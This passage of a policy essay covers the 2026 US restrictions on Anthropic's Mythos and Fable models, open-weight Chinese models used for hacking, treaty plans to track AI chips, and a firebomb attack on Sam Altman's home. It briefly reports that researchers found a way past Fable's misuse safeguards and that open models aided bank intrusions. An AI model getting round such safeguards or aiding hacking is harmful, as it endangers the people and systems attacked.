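- human officials who supervise AI systems and answer to elected politicians;
- new ways for citizens to take part in government, such as very large online deliberations;
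- small trials and planning exercises before a crisis, so that governments do not have to improvise.

Nearly all of these proposals restrain the state or make it more competent, but they do little about a criminal who runs a capable model on a private computer. The closest to addressing that problem is a brief suggestion that public safety may require limits on who can use AI's most powerful means of coordinating people, like those on access to dangerous biotechnology. Bullock and colleagues say it is paramount who controls such capabilities, but they do not say who should decide or how anyone could appeal. Anthropic and the US government had to settle both questions quickly the following year.

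### How the restrictions on Mythos and Fable came about

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and calls the decision a departure from how companies had previously released such models. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that its eventual goal was to let its users deploy models of this class safely.

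By June the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the first 50. It then released two versions of a newer model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while the version for a small group of partners, Mythos 5, had fewer. The US Commerce Department intervened three days later.

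| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Mythos Preview: about 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a small group of partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: no customers | The Commerce Department barred foreigners, and Anthropic then suspended everyone |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: over 100 US companies and agencies. Fable 5: no customers | The Commerce Department |
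| 1 July | Fable 5: the public worldwide. Mythos 5: approved US organisations | The Commerce Department and Anthropic |

The order of 12 June reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone.

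The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the two sides' conflicting descriptions of this discovery. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. When it later tested other models, including much weaker ones, all of them could reproduce the most worrying result in the Amazon report.

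Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. But the government did not publish a technical case that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted at the time that the government had not published the order or its legal basis either. If Anthropic's tests were sound, attackers could get anything the ban kept from them elsewhere.

### The legal basis

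Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), extending export controls to AI models and their use was unprecedented.

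The letter cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how the regulation could justify barring a Canadian accountant.

A more basic difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer but never obtains the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a "release" of technology stretches the term considerably. The Commerce Department itself issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

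Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build hacking tools already under export control. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

### What Anthropic changed to get Fable back

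The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main technical change, a new classifier. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. The new one blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, although the government had found the old ones inadequate.

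Anthropic also promised to let designated officials test future models before release if those models significantly advance capabilities that matter to national security. It promised to tell the government quickly about serious failures of its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging such failures. Anthropic proposes rating a failure by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June discovery would score low on the first measure, so officials using the scale would probably not have ordered a ban. A public standard would make government decisions more predictable, but companies that sell the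 models are a poor choice to write it alone.

Other companies soon accepted similar limits. On 26 June OpenAI said it would at first offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers approved by the government, SecurityWeek reported. It did so at officials' request, without a formal order. When Anthropic released new versions in September, it again gave the public the more heavily guarded one, Fable 5.1, and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

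### The gap left by open-weight models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because the model runs on computers that the company or its partners control. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded its parameters can keep running it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they reach the abilities of restricted American models some months later.

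On 16 June, four days after the Commerce Department's order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier, in February. Its overall ability matched that of an OpenAI model from December 2025, about six months earlier.

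Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. It first gave access only to selected security firms, and published the parameters after two weeks of safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding known software flaws, the skill defenders need most, but remained well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, which matters more to attackers. It scored 84.5% against 83.8% for Mythos 5 on a test of the first skill, and 54.4% against 78.0% on a test of the second (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

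But the relevant comparison for the April restriction is Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic originally withheld. In September an American AI developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. The restriction therefore delayed general access to this level of skill by roughly five months.

Those months were useful only if defenders used them. The 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners had found by June remain dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, and many organisations are slow to do so. The coverage of such a restriction also falls over time. It was nearly complete in April, when hardly anyone outside the programme had a comparable model, but much lower by September. Hammond had expected the opposite. In his forecast for 2028 to 2031, the gap between open and proprietary models has widened,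 partly because regulation and the risk of lawsuits have driven the most ambitious open projects underground.

Within days of the release of the open model GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to use it for attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In late September and early October, someone broke into the systems of several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker reportedly used a freely available Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

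### The House chairmen's report

The South Korean case appears in a report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November with the House Select Committee on China. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

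Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid the developers, so spending records are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

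*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. They include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and building American open-weight models to compete.

These measures address two different problems. One is that American businesses may come to depend on China, which better American models would help prevent. The other is that criminals can download a model that hacks well. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would not affect a criminal who breaks into South Korean banks. The chairmen worry that Z.ai gives away skills like those of Mythos Preview, but if the American open-weight alternative they want were as capable, criminals could download it too.

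### The dispute over closing the gap

By July the White House and Congress were considering proposals ranging from limits on open-weight models to an outright ban, and most of Silicon Valley opposed them, according to Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026). An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argued that open-weight models encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. The chairmen had conceded part of this in a July letter to DoorDash, accepting that companies might want an alternative to a few proprietary suppliers.

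Z.ai made a similar case about security, arguing that small teams and volunteers who maintain free software also need strong defensive tools and should not have to depend on a few companies for them, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Z.ai's list of 2,436 flaws in 269 free software projects gives some support to this argument. Critics replied that a developer's safeguards are much harder to enforce once people have downloaded a model and can alter it. Both claims are true, because open release helps defenders Anthropic would never have thought to invite but also helps attackers it would have refused.

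China could close part of the gap itself. Its authorities have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that the United States should respond by releasing its own open-weight models on a dependable schedule, not by imposing a ban. If China restricted access, fewer criminals abroad would get strong models, but an authoritarian government would be deciding who could have them.

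### Who watches and who decides

The restrictions led to more monitoring, though mostly by a company. Anthropic's classifiers screen what people ask Fable to do, and the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. This resembles Bostrom's panopticon in that software scans the activity of many innocent people for signs of danger. But it covers only what they do with one product, and a false alarm usually means they get an answer from an older model.

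To keep Fable available to Americans under the government's order, Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of each of its users, who by its own estimate numbered in the hundreds of millions. That would have been far more intrusive than shutting everyone out, which required no checks. A government that wants to restrict a popular technology without monitoring people may therefore have to take it away from everyone, which the public is unlikely to accept for long.

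Power moved to a small number of people. In April, Anthropic alone chose which organisations could use the most capable hacking model known to the public. By the end of June, federal officials were approving the users of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. One letter from the Commerce Department was enough to switch off a leading product around the world, although Hammond had expected liberal governments to grow weaker relative to companies. At least for now, the American state has much more power over companies within its reach than over files that people have already downloaded, and the department could do nothing about copies of GLM-5.2.

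Anthropic, the company subject to the order, had also defied the government earlier in the year by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply-chain risk". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable skills. This looks like the selective enforcement that proponents of the breakdown argument warn about. The limits on OpenAI's model two weeks later are some evidence that officials had a wider concern, but the government requested those limits, whereas it had given Anthropic an order.

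Whatever its motive, a government that can turn off a company's main product can punish the company for refusing to help with surveillance. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could spoil the sale. The promises Anthropic published in June do not mention surveillance or weapons, so they give no sign that it gave way on either.

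### Recourse for people who lost access

Anthropic got its model back through negotiation, which was possible because it already worked closely with several government departments. Its customers had less influence. They could go to court, but the order had cut them off within hours. One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada and sued on 23 June to have the order overturned. Talks between Anthropic and the government ended the ban a week later, before the legal arguments could matter much.

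Foreign organisations were in a weaker position. The approvals of 26 June went to American companies and agencies, and Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its international partners when Fable returned. A foreign bank that wanted to use Mythos 5 to check its own software depended on American officials who did not answer to voters in the bank's country and were not applying a standard set by Congress.

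Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an independent assessment, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, complained of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and noted that the same bureau was allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China. These critics accept that the state may restrict such models but object to its doing so by secret letter.

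### Switching to models that nobody monitors

The known harm so far is modest. The South Korean break-ins were serious crimes, but they did not threaten the state's monopoly on violence, so they are weak evidence for the diffusion argument. Nobody knows how many more attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The restrictions did not lead to disorder either, though customers who lost Fable complained and one sued.

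Others had a reason to switch. The law firm Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* concluded that firms should not let anything critical depend on a single model. A downloaded model is an attractive backup because no government can turn it off. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* observed in its discussion of GLM-5.2 that American restrictions were making such models more appealing.

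Customers without recourse can therefore quietly leave the system rather than turn to the violence predicted in the breakdown argument. Most of them are harmless, but each one moves some work from a service that screens for misuse to a model whose use nobody screens. If enough customers leave, the restriction covers less of this work, even though nobody has broken a rule.

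## Proposals to track and limit AI chips

Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, but governments might be able to stop anyone from training a more dangerous one, because training one still takes thousands of specialised chips. Two groups that fear superintelligence have drawn up detailed plans for the United States and China to do this together. One plan would halt AI progress, possibly for decades, and the other would slow it down. Critics expect such controls to give governments far too much power.

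### A treaty to stop large training runs

The stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit the number of arithmetic operations chips perform in a training run.

- **Up to 10²² operations:** anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.
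- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** the developer must show officials the code and data, and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- **Above 10²⁴:** training is illegal. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open-weight models when the draft appeared, took about three times as many operations.

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a registered facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters and send a list of them to a new international body, though according to an appendix, the smallest would probably take until the second year. Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, power meters and repeat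 runs of work that operators had declared to check that nobody was training new models. The United States and China might also get a remote switch to disable chips they could not verify.

The system would not cover phones, laptops or gaming computers. It would also exempt open-weight models that people already had, since Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using them. But nobody could legally use more than 10²³ operations to retrain an existing model, and a new open-weight model would have to stay under the general limit.

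The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. Officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations that seemed risky. Each country would set its own penalties. A footnote suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

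A country that broke the rules could face sanctions or lose its chips. If that failed, other members could sabotage its computers, seize its hardware or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. The same would apply to countries that never joined. A member could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind it, calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of" in its announcement, *AI 2040*, and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The American blogger Scott Alexander, who is not a named author, wrote parts of it and summarised it in *Introducing Plan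 A* (2026). The plan includes controls on AI chips.

1. Chip factories, their customers and data centers register with the government and admit inspectors. Customers need permission to resell chips.
2. The two governments trace the chips that already exist, using sales records and the huge amounts of electricity that big data centers consume. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5%.
3. These chips and all new ones go to licensed data centers. American auditors inspect the Chinese centers, and Chinese auditors inspect the American ones.
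4. Each country gains the power to halt the other's chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, where the chips would stop working without encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's would be in Canada and need messages from the United States. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the data centers.

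Plan A would allow far more computing power than MIRI's treaty. According to the passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, production of chips and robots could still quadruple every year, and by 2032 the United States could have the equivalent of five billion H100s. Companies would buy permits for chips and robots, and highly automated industry would operate only in monitored zones. The two governments would jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s. They would then hold the limit at about the level of the most brilliant people while AIs at that level worked out how to make superintelligence safe.

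Companies could not train new open-weight models after 2030, though nobody would search for old ones. Companies would have to publish their research instead, so that rivals with enough chips could build something comparable. People would not need a licence for a phone or laptop. If global output of consumer devices seemed likely to roughly double, governments might limit production through tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects this doubling in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

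Neither plan is close to becoming law. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and Alexander expects Plan A to remain outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029. The closest bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise AI that people already use. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. An American law would not bind China, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

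### Why AI chips differ from uranium

In 2023 an expert who had helped advise the US government on chip export controls argued that AI chips would be harder than uranium to control without invading people's privacy. People who want to control AI chips often cite uranium because governments have controlled it for decades without spying on everyone. But large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor reactors without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses. The expert spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

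On this view, strict chip controls intrude on nearly everyone and give enormous power to whoever runs them. The expert feared a permanent authoritarian society, possibly one so cruel that extinction would be better, and thought the danger especially great while democracies were already weakening. This is a severe form of the argument that restrictions lead to authoritarian control, but the expert still supported some export controls and some checks on who buys chips.

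The best reply to the expert's doubts about comparing chips to uranium is that chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one. If inspectors made sure that only slow cables connected the chips, people could still use existing models but could not train large new ones, and the inspectors would never have to read what anyone typed.

This works only as long as finished models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues admit that checking whether a finished model is doing something dangerous, such as research that leads to superintelligence, is much harder. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. AI now does a growing share of the leading labs' research, so inspectors might already need to know what people are asking it to do.

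Plan A involves more intrusive monitoring from the start. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that governments would have physical taps on data centers that let them read what people and AIs wrote to each other. The AI Futures Project expects almost the whole economy to depend on AI, so these taps could expose business plans, engineering designs and an opposition party's strategy.

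Plan A is meant to provide some privacy through AI services that keep no record of what customers ask. The critic notes that the full privacy guarantee would cover at most 100,000 H100s worldwide and a weaker guarantee up to 100 million, while up to 100 billion could run without the full one. Each country could punish the other for secretly training AI, but neither would have a comparable way to stop the other from reading its own citizens' conversations. The critic expects governments to drop the privacy rules and keep the rest.

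In reply to the critique, a member of the AI Futures Project argued that surveillance would be worse in the other likely futures, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. The member conceded that the United States and China could begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, and also said that the plan would still work with much more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. If so, the AI Futures Project would do well to drop the ban and extend the privacy guarantee, because the ban and the guarantee's limits are among the features critics dislike most.

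Even if only a few facilities need watching, inspections could expose many people to surveillance. Watching a plutonium facility meant watching the people who worked there, but a data center can hold the conversations of a hundred million people who have never been near it. The extent of the surveillance therefore depends on what inspectors can see once they are inside, whatever the number of buildings.

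### Who would restrain the governments

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and had earlier written with Bullock and Hammond about AI and the narrow corridor, criticized Plan A more broadly. The AI Futures Project quotes his criticism at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier argues that states have caused more of the worst horrors of the past than businesses have, and that taps on data centers and the power to shut down 90% of the chips used for training would give a state tools for repression. His strongest point is that the plan's checks would detect countries that break the deal but not governments that abuse it. He would rather let societies learn by trial and error, with stricter precautions for a few dangers such as engineered diseases.

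The AI Futures Project says Krier seriously misrepresents Plan A, which would spread advanced AI among more companies and countries. It also argues that he underestimates what governments can already do. An American president can use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to commandeer an AI company, or use export controls to destroy its income. By contrast, Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see how companies train AI and the reasons for any ban.

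The Fable affair supports part of this reply, because published training records might have helped outsiders judge whether the model was more dangerous than its rivals. But the government's order against the model was legally doubtful and short-lived, and a commenter on the exchange noted that officials who use such powers use up political capital and may lose in court. A treaty and the laws to carry it out would remove much of the legal doubt, so Plan A would give governments firmer legal powers while letting more people see how they used them. That might be a fair tradeoff in a country with independent courts and a free press, but in China the people who saw an abuse could do little about it.

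One member of the AI Futures Project admitted in the discussion that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects governments to handle that role badly. Scher and colleagues go further and acknowledge that a government could abuse their system's central facilities, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers. They suggest keeping each power narrow, sharing control among countries and making the system transparent.

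The treaty's proponents mainly argue that the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys orders, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control it, with hardly any way to remove them. The case for the treaty therefore depends heavily on a forecast of how soon superintelligence will arrive. Someone who expects it within a few years has to choose between two concentrations of power, and might reasonably prefer the treaty because it includes inspectors. For those who expect AI to develop more slowly, supporting the treaty would mean accepting its dangers to avoid one that may never come.

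The critics also ask how the two governments would settle their disagreements. In Plan A's story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method but Chinese regulators do not, so the American president calls Xi Jinping, and the two bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives way. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements between countries usually exist to replace such contests with a procedure. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design, but that even the loose version would be better than the present situation.

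MIRI's treaty has more procedures, but they mostly protect the two strongest members. At first only the United States and China would sit on the council that runs it, and its decisions would need both countries' consent. They could amend the treaty for every other member without a vote. A smaller country could ask the council to change rules it thought unfair, but the council could refuse. As drafted, either the United States or China could also veto a surprise inspection of its own sites, or a finding that it had used force wrongly.

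### Controlled medicines and existing customer checks

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander complains that opponents of Plan A call ordinary regulation a dictatorship. He compares the chip rules with American rules for potentially addictive medicines, such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies must register and admit inspectors, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Patients put up with paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but this has not made the United States a police state. Alexander thinks chips would be easier to regulate, because fewer and larger companies make them. He guesses that chipmaking would go from about as annoying as the average American industry to more annoying than 95% of American industries.

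He also lists rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026, as part of a policy of allowing some chip sales to China:

- chipmakers must check their customers' identities, as banks do, and show that those customers check their own customers;
- they must certify that customers have promised not to disclose the parameters of any AI they train on the chips without telling the US government;
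- they must certify the physical security at their customers' customers;
- an outside laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported.

Alexander follows chip news a little and does not remember hearing about any of these checks. He is right that people who accept them can hardly object to registration itself. But none of the checks on the list lets a foreign government halt an American data center or lets officials read what passes through it, and those are the parts of Plan A that worry its critics most.

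The comparison with medicines also gives the critics some support. Because millions of people take these medicines, the government ended up with records of individual patients as well as factories. Alexander himself notes that the ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning, street searches and Mexican drug cartels. Drug control has been mild in some cases and brutal in others, and which kind chip controls would resemble depends largely on how easily people could hide the chips and how badly they wanted them.

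### How many computers would need watching

Large data centers are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a small city and have power lines that satellites can see. Smaller ones are easier to hide. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates for clusters of different sizes.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | How hard it would be to find |
|---|---|---|
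| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |

Mid-sized clusters are difficult to police because a few hundred chips might fit unnoticed in an ordinary building and could still break the limit within weeks or months. To find them, governments would need sales records, informants and undercover police posing as chip dealers. These methods are normal in criminal investigations, and hardly anyone with less than half a million dollars' worth of chips would come under suspicion.

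Ordinary devices pose almost no problem at present. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Small, scattered chips also work together very badly. The largest successful training run on scattered chips reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips rather than ordinary devices. China's government could perhaps conscript enough phones, but not in secret. The objection that limits on training would require monitoring everyone's laptop therefore does not hold for now.

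However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold every year. To offer the same protection, the limit of 16 unregistered chips would therefore have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, even one H100 would be too many. After four years, training would need 1/81 (1/3⁴) as many operations, so a model that would now take two years to train on 16 chips would take nine days. If the same reduction applied to training on phones and computers, a plotter would need about 0.1% of them instead of 5% to 10%. That is still millions of machines, but the number would keep falling.

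The control argument's second premise, that the state has to watch everyone who might try, would gradually become true. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers effectively, and say that trying to is certainly not morally desirable. Alexander thinks no deal between countries that distrust each other can survive once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI. He adds that stopping the trend completely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

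The two plans respond to this in nearly opposite ways. MIRI would ban research that reduces the computation needed for training, monitoring researchers to avoid having to monitor computers. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, which is few enough to interview. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many millions know the basics. One good idea can also save years of work. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. If an idea like that could come from someone outside the 5,000, the monitoring would have to cover more people.

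Plan A would make companies publish their methods, partly to reduce their incentive to invent new ones. Regulators would ban only the most dangerous lines of research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement called this inadequate, because published research might lead to a superhuman AI that ran on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to let only vetted researchers work on advanced AI and to punish anyone who spread the results. Another commenter warned that the American and Chinese governments would then both know the efficient method and could each use it in secret. A member of the project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's dangers, but was open to restrictions if the political will existed and someone found a way to limit the harm.

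Plan A accepts that chip controls will eventually stop working, and aims to finish making superintelligence safe before then. This is more realistic than assuming that a few inspectors can contain the technology forever. But it also means that the plan can promise light surveillance only for a limited time, and nobody knows how to work out how long. If the safety research took longer than that, governments would have to choose between letting the deal lapse and monitoring far more people.

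### Smuggling

Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China despite American export controls. At roughly $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $3 billion to $30 billion. The upper figure exceeds what Mexican traffickers earn in a year from wholesale drug sales in the United States, yet as far as is known, chip smuggling has caused nothing like Mexico's violence. One likely reason is that the buyers have mostly broken American rules, not Chinese ones, and so can still rely on Chinese courts and police. They would lose that protection under a treaty that both governments enforced. Violence would still be bad for business, however, because anyone who wants to use thousands of chips needs a building, a large supply of electricity and skilled staff.

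The breakdown argument is more convincing about incomplete coverage than about gang wars. If someone kept 1,000 smuggled chips together, 1% of the lower estimate, they could break MIRI's limit in 12 days. Plan A tolerates more leakage. The AI Futures Project expects to miss 1.5% of chips, and calculates that a country that hid all of its share would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI. Someone who cheats with a few missed chips may remain far behind everyone else, whereas a single missed laboratory could release a deadly pathogen. If the calculation is right, chip controls can work with imperfect coverage for about a decade, provided that training does not come to need much less computing power in that time.

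### What happens if the deal fails

A leaky or short-lived restriction could still do more harm than none. Plan A lets countries accumulate enormous numbers of chips while holding back the AI that runs on them. If the deal collapsed, they could suddenly use all those chips and set off an intelligence explosion that might not otherwise have happened, a danger Forethought calls "dry tinder". MIRI's treaty reduces this danger by letting the council limit chip production.

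Plan A relies instead on the threat of destruction. A country that broke the deal would lose its data centers before it could use them, much as a country that launched nuclear missiles would expect to be hit in return. Radar can detect missiles, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that an equally clear warning of dangerous AI is unlikely. Experts would argue about whether a training run broke the rules while a president decided whether to wreck another country's economy. A country that depended less on AI might even start the destruction on purpose, because its rival would lose more.

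The critique also questions whether China would join. It puts the American lead in AI at only about eight months and notes that China leads in many other areas, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. A confident China might see no reason to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. The AI Futures Project answers that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. That is plausible, but both countries would have to want the deal at the same time.

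### Countries that refuse to join

Under MIRI's treaty, members would generally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. This would give those countries a reason to join, but also a grievance, because they would lose access to an ordinary industrial product unless they accepted rules that two other governments can rewrite. Smugglers would find eager buyers in these countries, and perhaps official protection.

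The treaty is meant to keep the use of force predictable, which is also central to Yudkowsky's defence of it. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or overthrow a government, and except in an emergency it would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries outside the treaty, some of which might have nuclear weapons, would not have made that promise.

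The rules also favour the attacker. The treaty presumes that anyone who trains an AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a country that trained a large model for its hospitals could have to prove its innocence to avoid being bombed. It would have no court to appeal to, because the council that reviews attacks would consist, at least at first, of the two countries most able to carry them out.

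Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but inspectors knew less about Iran's uranium after those strikes than before. A government that lost its data centers in the same way would have good reason to replace them with smaller, dispersed sites and keep inspectors out.

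## The 2026 firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home and the argument over lawful force

Yudkowsky thinks states should be ready to bomb an illegal data center, but he opposes all violence by individuals against AI companies. He defended that distinction in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026. One reader replied that states can be lawless too, and that people with no lawful way to protect themselves will act for themselves. The attack is an unusual case for the breakdown argument because the accused man was apparently angry that nobody had stopped a technology.

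### The attack and the prosecution

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, the firebomb set fire to a gate at one of two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. Soon after 5 a.m., police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt at either place. The FBI agent Villalobos (2026) writes in *Criminal Complaint* that security cameras appear to show the same man at both places.

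Police found a document on Moreno-Gama that suggests a motive. Its author says he killed or tried to kill Altman, warns of "our impending extinction" from AI, and lists the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He also writes that anyone who urges others to kill must set an example to prove he is sincere.

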